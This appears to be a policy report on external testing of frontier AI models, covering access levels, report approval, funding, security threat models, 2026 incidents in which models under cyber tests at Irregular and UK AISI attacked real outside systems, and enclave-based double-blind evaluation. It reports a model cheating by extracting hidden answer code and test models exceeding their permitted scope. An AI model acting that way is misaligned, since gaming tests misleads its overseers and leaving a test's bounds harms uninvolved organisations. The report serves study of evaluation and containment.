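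METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that it can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

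METR relied much more on company information in some of its other 2026 work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR used this to assess whether AI agents used in those companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Many tests are tied to a product release, but this exercise covered models regardless of whether they would be released to the public.

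Testers also need enough computing power, but the access levels do not specify how much. In a UK AISI cyber test, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A tester with deep access but a low token limit could therefore seriously underestimate a model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to draw out its models' full ability and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex. The advice should make low scores more believable, provided evaluators can still try methods the company did not suggest.

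### What the EU Code and AEF-1 require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Fortune (2026) reports that, under the Code, developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing. Charnock and colleagues describe the terms in more detail. Companies that sign the Code must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most systemic risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time. Where relevant, evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, the training data and past test results. The teams must also examine how well the safeguards withstand attack.

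For monitoring after release, signatories must give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. They also believe that AL1, AL2 and AL3 correspond to the Code's three standards for appropriate access: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They acknowledge that the Code can be interpreted in other ways. A company could accept the 20-day period and still dispute how much it must reveal about its training data.

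AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess what they are testing. AEF-1 also recommends giving them system prompts, training details, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and letting them fine-tune a model if its users can. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards METR has contributed to, so evaluators helped set the conditions for their own work.

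The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, by contrast advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. The two positions are compatible if the evaluator and developer agree on what a test needs. If they disagree, the evaluator can cite AEF-1 to ask for more and the developer can cite the forum to offer less. Neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies exactly when a test requires each type of access, and Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels to make it easier to negotiate.

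### Who approves the final report

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and leave its judgements about risk alone. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. However, the contract gave OpenAI broader powers, including the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. That right would have covered one of METR's main conclusions if the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared had still been private. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

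OpenAI says it reviewed some outside evaluations for confidentiality and accuracy before the evaluators published them, including Apollo Research's report on o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5. An accuracy review can catch mistakes, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute interpretations. UK AISI, as a government body, also withholds some results itself.

The material companies cut can be fairly minor. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed what was missing from the public version of a METR report on an OpenAI model. The cuts included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but they can see from the list what kind of evidence is missing.

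METR negotiated different terms for its report on the four companies' internal models. It wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report itself.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Report on four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the public text | OpenAI | METR, although each company approves the release of its own non-public information |
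| What the company may cut | By contract, any conclusion about risk that depends on non-public information | Its own non-public information, which it may also ask METR to anonymise |
| What readers learn about cuts | METR describes the review and reports no change to its conclusions | A summary statement, plus a note wherever METR considers a cut highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Whether the company can withdraw | METR may publish anything that rests only on public information | Yes, silently, until it approves the use of any of its non-public information |
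| Payment to METR | None, but free access and tokens | None, but free access and tokens |

The companies saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. No company could veto the report, which is a clear improvement on the earlier arrangement. But companies could withdraw silently, which weakens this safeguard because readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing what the report was likely to find. The rule on disclosing cuts also depends on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting detail without any note in the text.

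In another arrangement, Anthropic has written the risk assessment and METR has reviewed it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full draft and the redacted version. METR also received the full text of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its review described the cuts made for the public version (METR, 2026). An evaluator that has read both versions can tell readers whether the missing passages matter.

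METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with catastrophic risk from models automating AI research. It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to make the changes anticipated in the updated review.

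### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors in money, credit for using its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to rate a model too favorably. A paid evaluator still has reason to stay on good terms with a company that may hire it again.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use significant free access to the companies' models. Its income comes from donors, apart from a small part that comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can now raise large sums without taking the industry's money. Smaller organisations may find this harder. Tech Policy Press carried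 a proposal for developers to pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and insufficient. Evaluators would then not depend on fees from the company they were testing, but the money would still come from the industry, and under the proposal the Frontier Model Forum would launch the fund.

Outside testers may depend on companies more for access than for money. METR took no payment for its report on the four companies, but it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the work. It offered the silent exit, seldom contested cuts and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and of little relevance to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these choices is a reason to take those conclusions seriously. But a pooled fund would not have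 prevented any of these choices, because the companies could still have refused to take part.

METR's evaluation record fits this explanation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators can test such models without permission, but they need the developer's consent to test a closed model before release.

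### Whether deeper access is too risky

Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need. The developers' concerns have a basis. A dishonest tester could use a model with reduced safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and a tester who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Researchers have also shown ways to recover some of a model's internal parameters at the deepest level of access.

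Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries, including finance and medicine, manage similar risks when they admit outside inspectors, through practices such as reading rooms on the company's premises, escorts and background checks. Developers could add contracts with clear rules of engagement, accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything a tester does. Testers could also run many of the deeper tests through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

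The reply is convincing for AL2. Companies have already provided much of this access, some of it to ordinary customers, who have been able to fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. A developer would struggle to explain why a vetted evaluator should get less. But AL2 also includes fine-tuning without the usual filters, which could produce a more dangerous model than customers are allowed to make. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI details of their safety filters, including documented vulnerabilities, so they accept that some outsiders can handle very sensitive material.

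The case for AL3 is less certain. An inspector who copies a drug formula still needs a factory to make the drug, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. Without a trial on a closed model, the claim that existing safeguards would suffice rests mainly on analogy. Work inside the companies provides some encouraging evidence. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and another three-week exercise at OpenAI included a tester from Redwood Research. Both found new vulnerabilities. These exercises show that a developer can host outsiders in a sensitive part of its operations and learn from it, although neither amounted to white-box access to a model.

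The danger also depends on more than the depth of access. After incidents in outside cyber tests in 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. A tester with both can cause serious harm without seeing inside the model, so AL1 needs strong security as well.

Security concerns do little to explain why testing periods are so short. A dishonest tester could copy secrets in the first week, and three more weeks would add much less risk than the original decision to grant access. Charnock and colleagues say the main drawbacks of a longer period are the staff time it takes and a possible delay to the release. They add that the model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators end up testing something different from the product. Developers could address this by letting evaluators repeat the most important tests on the final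 version.

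## Securing outside testers' access, and where security has failed

A developer that lets an outsider test its model also relies on that outsider's staff, passwords and computers. Most security planning for these arrangements focuses on preventing leaks, but in the best-documented failures of 2026, models under test reached the systems of organisations not involved in the tests.

### The RUSI taskforce's threat model

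Hurel and colleagues based their May 2026 study on the work of a RUSI taskforce, which examined what could go wrong when outsiders test closed models and how to prevent it. They consulted 39 experts through three workshops and individual discussions. Contributors included Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, and Omer Nevo, a co-founder of the testing company Irregular. The study covers testing by companies and independent researchers but leaves out government regulators.

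It names seven security risks. Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model, by taking its weights (the numbers that training produces) or by training an imitation on its answers. In capability reconstruction, someone learns enough about how a developer trained its model to build a similar one. Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model, such as a hidden backdoor. A jailbreak gets past the model's safeguards without changing the model. Accidental exposure happens without an attacker. Credential compromise (stolen logins) and access persistence (accounts that still work after a project ends) make every other attack easier.

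The study's matrix sets these risks against eight kinds of access. It has an extra column for weaponisation (using a model to cause real harm), which Hurel and colleagues treat as a possible outcome of the other failures. A dash marks a combination they consider not applicable.

| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
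|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
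| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and network connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A high rating means the access is a primary route for the threat, which would be much harder to carry out without it. A medium rating means the access helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how often a threat occurs or how much damage it does. For example, accidental exposure has a high rating in the matrix for both test results and model internals, though losing a model's weights would usually be far worse than losing a set of scores.

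In the row for evaluation data and results, only accidental exposure is rated high. Results can show an attacker which weaknesses a developer knows about, but they do not provide the model. They are easier to leak than weights, which are enormous files that sit on a developer's servers. Results are ordinary documents that evaluators write up, discuss with colleagues and send to the developer in draft, and each copy could be exposed by mistake.

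The low overall rating is a poor guide to how carefully an evaluator should store this material, because one row covers everything from benchmark scores to complete threat models. The Frontier Model Forum would publish the scores but keep the threat models mostly private. A matrix with separate rows for scores, transcripts and threat models would better help someone decide what to encrypt and what to delete.

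All the ratings are expert judgements rather than measured rates. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their examples come from outside AI testing. Their example of credential theft is the 2025 attack on Salesloft, whose chatbot connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Attackers stole the tokens the chatbot used to log in and copied large amounts of customer data with them. If an evaluator holds logins for several developers, a similar theft could expose them all. Hurel and colleagues recommend collecting data on real incidents and revising the matrix as the evidence grows.

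It also distinguishes deliberate attacks, accidents and misbehaviour by the model itself, and concentrates on the first two. That choice looked reasonable for a study about protecting developers' secrets, but the incidents of 2026 exposed the gap it left.

### Controls from vetting to breach notice

Hurel and colleagues also list controls for each risk and assign them either to the developer or to the developer and evaluator jointly. They make no control the evaluator's job alone. In the order of a typical engagement, the main ones are:

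| Stage | Control | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Vet the evaluator, screen its staff and assess its security | Both |
| Setting up access | Give each person only what the task requires | Developer |
| Logging in | Require a second form of identification and a hardware key | Developer |
| During testing | Log sessions, review them and watch for unusual activity | Both |
| During testing | Check patterns of queries for signs of copying | Developer |
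| End of the project | Make credentials expire automatically | Developer |
| End of the project | Close accounts and look for dormant ones | Both |
| After testing | Store transcripts securely, then destroy them | Both |
| After a breach | Notify the other party | Both |

Vetting reduces the chance of admitting a dishonest tester, but an honest one can still lose a password. Least privilege, the principle of giving each person only the access they need, limits what a thief gains from a stolen account. A hardware key, a small physical device required to log in, keeps out someone who has only tricked a tester into revealing a password. Automatic expiry closes accounts that people might forget to close.

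Logging helps only if somebody reads the logs. It also creates another sensitive record, since a full log of a red-teaming session contains every dangerous answer the model gave. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to have policies for storing, sending and keeping transcripts, and contracts that require the transcripts to be destroyed. But destroying them too soon would leave later investigators with nothing to search. Developers investigating the 2026 incidents had to search transcripts that were months old. It might be safer for the evaluator to delete its copy and the developer to keep one under tight control, although an outside reviewer would then depend on the developer for evidence.

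The study recommends breach notification but leaves the deadline to the contract. It also suggests that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours.

Both sides handle the same secrets, so it makes sense for them to share responsibility for security, but each may assume that the other has made a check. A contract can prevent this by naming one organisation to carry out each control and another to confirm that it was carried out.

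### Apollo Research's rules for its own staff

Apollo Research has published part of its security policy, which it wrote as an early-stage organisation and expected to revise. Under the policy, everyone involved in a collaboration should be under a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo also aims to build internal interfaces that hide the model's identity, so that a researcher running a test sees "model 1" instead of the developer's name. The researcher can still do the work but could reveal less in a careless conversation.

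METR's animal codenames serve a similar purpose. Neither method would stop a determined insider from identifying a model, because its style and abilities can reveal which one it is. Hurel and colleagues list such behavioural fingerprinting among the risks of even the most basic access. Hiding names works best against accidents, which are also the main danger in the matrix's row on test results.

For tests that require access to a model's internals, Apollo offers to work in a constantly watched room at the developer's offices, on computers with no outside connection. It would also consider letting the developer run some of its tests, under oversight where necessary. The first option keeps the weights on the developer's premises, while the second lets the developer see those tests. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected parts of a computer, are one way to avoid choosing between the two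 options, and the next section covers them.

Every new Apollo project starts as "secret", known only to selected people. Someone then has to make the case for moving it to "private", which opens it to all staff and perhaps a few outsiders, or to "public". By default the director decides, after consulting whoever proposed the project. Starting with secrecy prevents harm if a busy researcher forgets to classify a project, though it may also delay useful research.

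Apollo tries to limit the danger of what it creates. It often plans to study a dangerous behaviour as separate components that are much less dangerous alone, and it does not train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour. This limits what a thief could steal even if passwords fail.

The policy gives no details of Apollo's technical security because Apollo considers it unwise to publish them. A developer can ask about them privately before granting access, but the public cannot compare evaluators' security. If evaluators were independently inspected against a shared standard, they could publish that they had passed without describing their defences.

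### From the LLaMA leak to Claude Mythos Preview

Giving outsiders the model itself led to an early security failure. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA, a language model it was developing, to approved researchers. Someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection.

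Testers of closed models now usually send prompts to a copy on the developer's servers, so they have no model file to leak. But people without permission may still find a way to use that copy.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. About 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, received access so that they could strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat also gained access on the day of the public announcement. One of them was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one. The group had reportedly guessed where the model was, partly from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, which supplies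 AI training services. Bloomberg also reported that the group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments. That supports Bloomberg's account of where the suspected breach happened, but not its other details, such as who the users were or what they did.

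If the account is right, several of the taskforce's controls are relevant. Least privilege would have restricted the contractor to the models the job required. Individual logins with hardware keys would have kept out people who knew only where the model was, but would not have stopped an authorised user from helping friends. Monitoring might have detected use unrelated to the contractor's work. If the group still had access when Bloomberg published, nobody had yet found and closed the accounts involved. The reported link to Mercor points to another problem, because a leak at one supplier can help someone get in through another.

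David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. An example with invented rates supports his reasoning. If each of 2,000 users had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking or losing access in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 86%, compared with about 1% for a team of ten evaluators. Evaluators often have models with fewer safeguards, but the comparison shows why a small testing team can be a smaller risk than a large early-access programme. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The Discord report is weak evidence for that, since a contractor's access does not show whether a foreign government has breached it.

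### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and tests whether models can attack them. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that the company has about 35 employees and raised $80 million in 2025. Its customers include several of the largest AI developers.

In mid-2026, developers began to disclose that tests at Irregular, and separately at UK AISI, had affected real organisations. In both sets of incidents, models took their assigned hacking exercise beyond its intended boundaries and acted against outside systems or people without authorisation.

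Anthropic found the problem at Irregular by searching old transcripts. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models had broken out of a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about it.

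Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents, in April. It reached two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had overlooked. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This turned up no other incidents as serious. Preparing evidence for an outsider had exposed a gap in the company's own review, so independent investigations can help even before the investigator starts work.

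In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it had unintentionally left internet access available and had given a fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. Its staff had checked the name but missed the match. The company reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But Irregular normally carries out thousands of runs before a model's release. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

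Irregular also traced the issue to a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that the first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The open internet connection is a plausible common cause, but correcting one scenario would not have removed it.

Lahav told a Bloomberg conference on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured and that Irregular had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The quick repair shows that the fault was simple, although it had taken months to find.

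Irregular says the delay occurred because logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about almost everything. That explains why nobody spotted the models' actions, but it doesn't explain why nobody spotted the internet connection, which a tester can check for before a run begins without reading any logs. Time pressure may have contributed, because Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

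### Who told whom

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI published its account on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its involvement that week. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had informed all the relevant developers in late July.

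The developers therefore learned quickly, while the public saw what looked like a series of unrelated accidents. On 7 August, Irregular would not tell a reporter whether it had other affected customers (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Constantin's dates are right, Irregular had told Google by then. In a statement published later in August, Irregular said it was publishing after all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google's confirmation came weeks after that statement.

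A testing company has good reason to let its customers speak first, since they pay it and their contracts may require silence. But other organisations that run similar tests needed to know that a shared supplier had a fault, and the separate announcements made the cause harder to see. Irregular could have disclosed the fault and the number of customers without naming any. The Record quoted a critic who complained that outside readers had no way to disprove anything in Irregular's August statement.

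The affected organisations had not agreed to the tests, and the first two that Anthropic reached learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic told them. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any of the victims was considering legal action, and none of the four companies answered.

### What Irregular and the developers changed

Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to agree on each test's setup with customers in writing and to recheck fictional names before every run, because someone can register a matching domain after the first check. It also promised a white paper on safe testing. OpenAI's review of its outside testing will also cover isolation, credential handling, when to stop a test and whom to notify.

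Anthropic went further and paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices that it then asked of every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation.
- Have the model probe the test environment for weaknesses first, under close human supervision.
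- Confirm that the task is possible, because a model facing an impossible one is more likely to look for a way around it.
- State which systems are off limits, as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end any that leaves its permitted scope.

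The first practice would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, and the last would have limited them. Anthropic has resumed outside testing on these terms and follows them itself. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

In the same account, Anthropic admits that the company-wide security effort it began in April overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but for most third-party evaluations it had only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic had far more money and staff than Irregular, but it also missed the open connection.

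Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model departs from what its developer intends. After a fuller analysis in September, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence about their surroundings in a biased way. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Under either reading, testers should not rely on a model to behave well while they are still testing its behaviour.

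### UK AISI's tests on the open internet

UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access to download tools and turned off the developers' cyber filters, because it wanted to see what the models could do with the resources of a real attacker. It ran 122 tests with seven models on two simulated networks and identified 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the tests (8%).

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the alert within minutes and had stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found no evidence that the activity caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

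The problem lasted about three days at AISI, compared with months at Irregular. AISI had a security team watching its network but lacked monitoring designed to follow the test itself, which could have raised the alarm sooner. AISI's models had permission to use the internet, and errors in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits, so the 8% rate does not show that AISI was more careless than Irregular.

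The boundaries were also unclear. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not. They did not explain what the models could do on the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons says this is one of five possible contributing factors in AISI's technical report. AISI says that instructions about internet use had not seemed necessary before. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

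Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI notified the software platform GitHub, worked with it to alert affected users and remove what the models had left behind, and contacted other affected parties. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery. Irregular had reported its own discovery to OpenAI in two days. Telling OpenAI sooner could have helped, because other testers might have been using the same model with similar settings.

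AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer controls on what a test machine can reach, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review with METR.

Experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that people had asked the systems to hack, and that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind the incident. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is more worried about the models, noting that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers despite their strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's argument fits the Irregular cases well, since their main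 cause was a connection that nobody had meant to leave open. Hobbhahn's is stronger for the AISI cases, where some models exceeded their task even when they had the instructions to complete it properly.

### The gap in the threat model

Almost none of the controls in the RUSI study would have stopped these incidents. Hardware keys and expiring accounts keep out unauthorized users, but these testers had permission to use the models, their passwords were safe and nobody stole anything. The problem was that their tests affected people who weren't involved.

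The gap is visible in the matrix's row for tools and network connections, which rates only jailbreaks and access persistence. It marks accidental exposure and weaponisation as not applicable, although a network connection allowed the tests at Irregular and AISI to affect real systems. Hurel and colleagues use accidental exposure to mean sensitive information getting out, and weaponisation to mean an adversary using a model to do harm, so neither category covers an authorised test that damages a bystander.

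The study recommends restricted environments for some tests, joint security standards, and protocols for unexpected discoveries. These recommendations could be extended to cover containment. The matrix also needs a column for harm to outsiders. Access to tools and networks should be rated high in that column under the study's definition, because the incidents could not have happened without a connection.

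### What small evaluators can be expected to secure

Small organisations have less capacity to catch security mistakes, but larger ones make them too, so Irregular's size does not fully explain its failures. A company with 35 employees cannot easily staff a security team around the clock, and Irregular was running thousands of simulations to deadlines of two or three days. AISI's own security team found the problem there much faster. But AISI also made a basic misjudgement about internet access, Anthropic overlooked its suppliers during a major security drive, and Meta lost control of LLaMA despite its resources.

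The concentration of work in a few firms is a more distinctive problem. Four rival developers had relied on the same company, so one fault affected them all. Suppose any testing company has a 10% chance of making such an error in a given year. The chance that all four developers are affected is 0.01% if each uses a different company, and 10% if they share one. The expected number of affected developers is 0.4 in both cases, but with a shared supplier the failures happen together and can disrupt testing across the industry.

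Sharing a supplier also helped, because once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could fix it for every customer and warn the others within days. If four separate companies had done the work, each might have had to discover its own mistake. Developers that spread their work across more evaluators can keep some of this benefit by requiring them to report containment failures to a common body, with customers' names removed.

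Commercial pressure alone may not be enough to improve security, because there are so few specialist evaluators that developers cannot easily threaten to switch. According to Globes, OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to work with Irregular. They may have been right to, since the company cooperated with the investigation and now has a strong reason to be careful.

Strict entry requirements could make that shortage worse. Anthropic's new practices call for hardened test environments, repeated checks and live monitoring, which are easier for a large company to provide than for a small non-profit. If each developer sets its own rules, evaluators will also have to meet several sets of them. A common standard would reduce the cost, and developers could pay for the inspections or supply monitoring tools they have already built for themselves.

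A developer could also host the whole test, so that a small evaluator has much less to secure. But the developer could then see the questions and watch how the evaluator works, and readers would have to trust that the developer had not used what it saw to improve the result.

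## Testing a model while both sides keep their secrets

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that most proposals for outside testing protect the developer's secrets but leave the evaluator's questions exposed on the developer's servers. If the developer hands over a copy of the model, it risks exposing its own secrets. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. A double-blind evaluation hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

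### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues say a mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs information the other wants to hide. The model's owner M has private information P_M and needs information R_M from the evaluator E, who has private information P_E and needs R_E from the owner. Formally, the problem exists when the sets P_M and R_E overlap and the sets P_E and R_M also overlap.

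Evaluators often need access that developers would rather withhold. Developers can run a model without reading the evaluator's secret questions, but they want assurance that the tester is staying within the agreed limits. The simplest way to get it is to watch the session, which reveals the questions. The session logs that Hurel and colleagues recommend for security also reveal them.

A developer can promise not to store an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator has no good way to check. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set away from the company's servers. Even an honest developer could accidentally train on logged questions, and Trask and colleagues cite research showing that such contamination inflates the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

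Knowing the method can be enough to spoil a test. Volkswagen's cars detected the American emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and their emission controls worked properly only during it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would not need to detect a test automatically, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

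An evaluator's secrecy also limits how much the developer can help. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the company already knows. OpenAI's general advice on running its models is an example, since the company can give it without seeing any of the evaluator's questions.

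A neutral intermediary could hold both the model and the test. This would require no new technology, but each side would have to trust the intermediary with all its secrets. Secure enclaves let both sides rely partly on hardware instead.

### How an enclave test works

A secure enclave keeps its contents hidden even from the operator of the machine. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who inspected that memory would find only scrambled data.

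Encryption alone does not show what the program inside will do with the data, so attestation provides cryptographic evidence of which program is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short code that changes if the software changes at all. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, and each side compares them with the hashes of the software it agreed to use. The report also includes a random number that the person checking it chose, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

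A hash is useful only if both sides know which software produced it. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, any outsider can rebuild the file and confirm the hash. Without such reproducible builds, the hash shows that a fixed program is running but not what the program does.

Trask and colleagues explain the basic idea with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They both read a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes the data. Once attestation confirms that this program is running, each can safely send in a balance.

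A model test is harder because the code for running the model and the code for marking the answers may also be secret. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets each side black out parts of its code. A companion tool, syft-restrict, checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. In outline, a test then works as follows:

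1. The developer and evaluator agree on the test, and one of them starts the enclave. The host can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to develop their code.
4. Each side sends its code and its secret material to the enclave through an encrypted connection.
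5. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the approved code, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

### What the two sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip makers. An impostor could produce a convincing attestation report if a chip's secret numbers leaked, or if a manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to vouch for its chips. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to target one victim. They also assume that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude.

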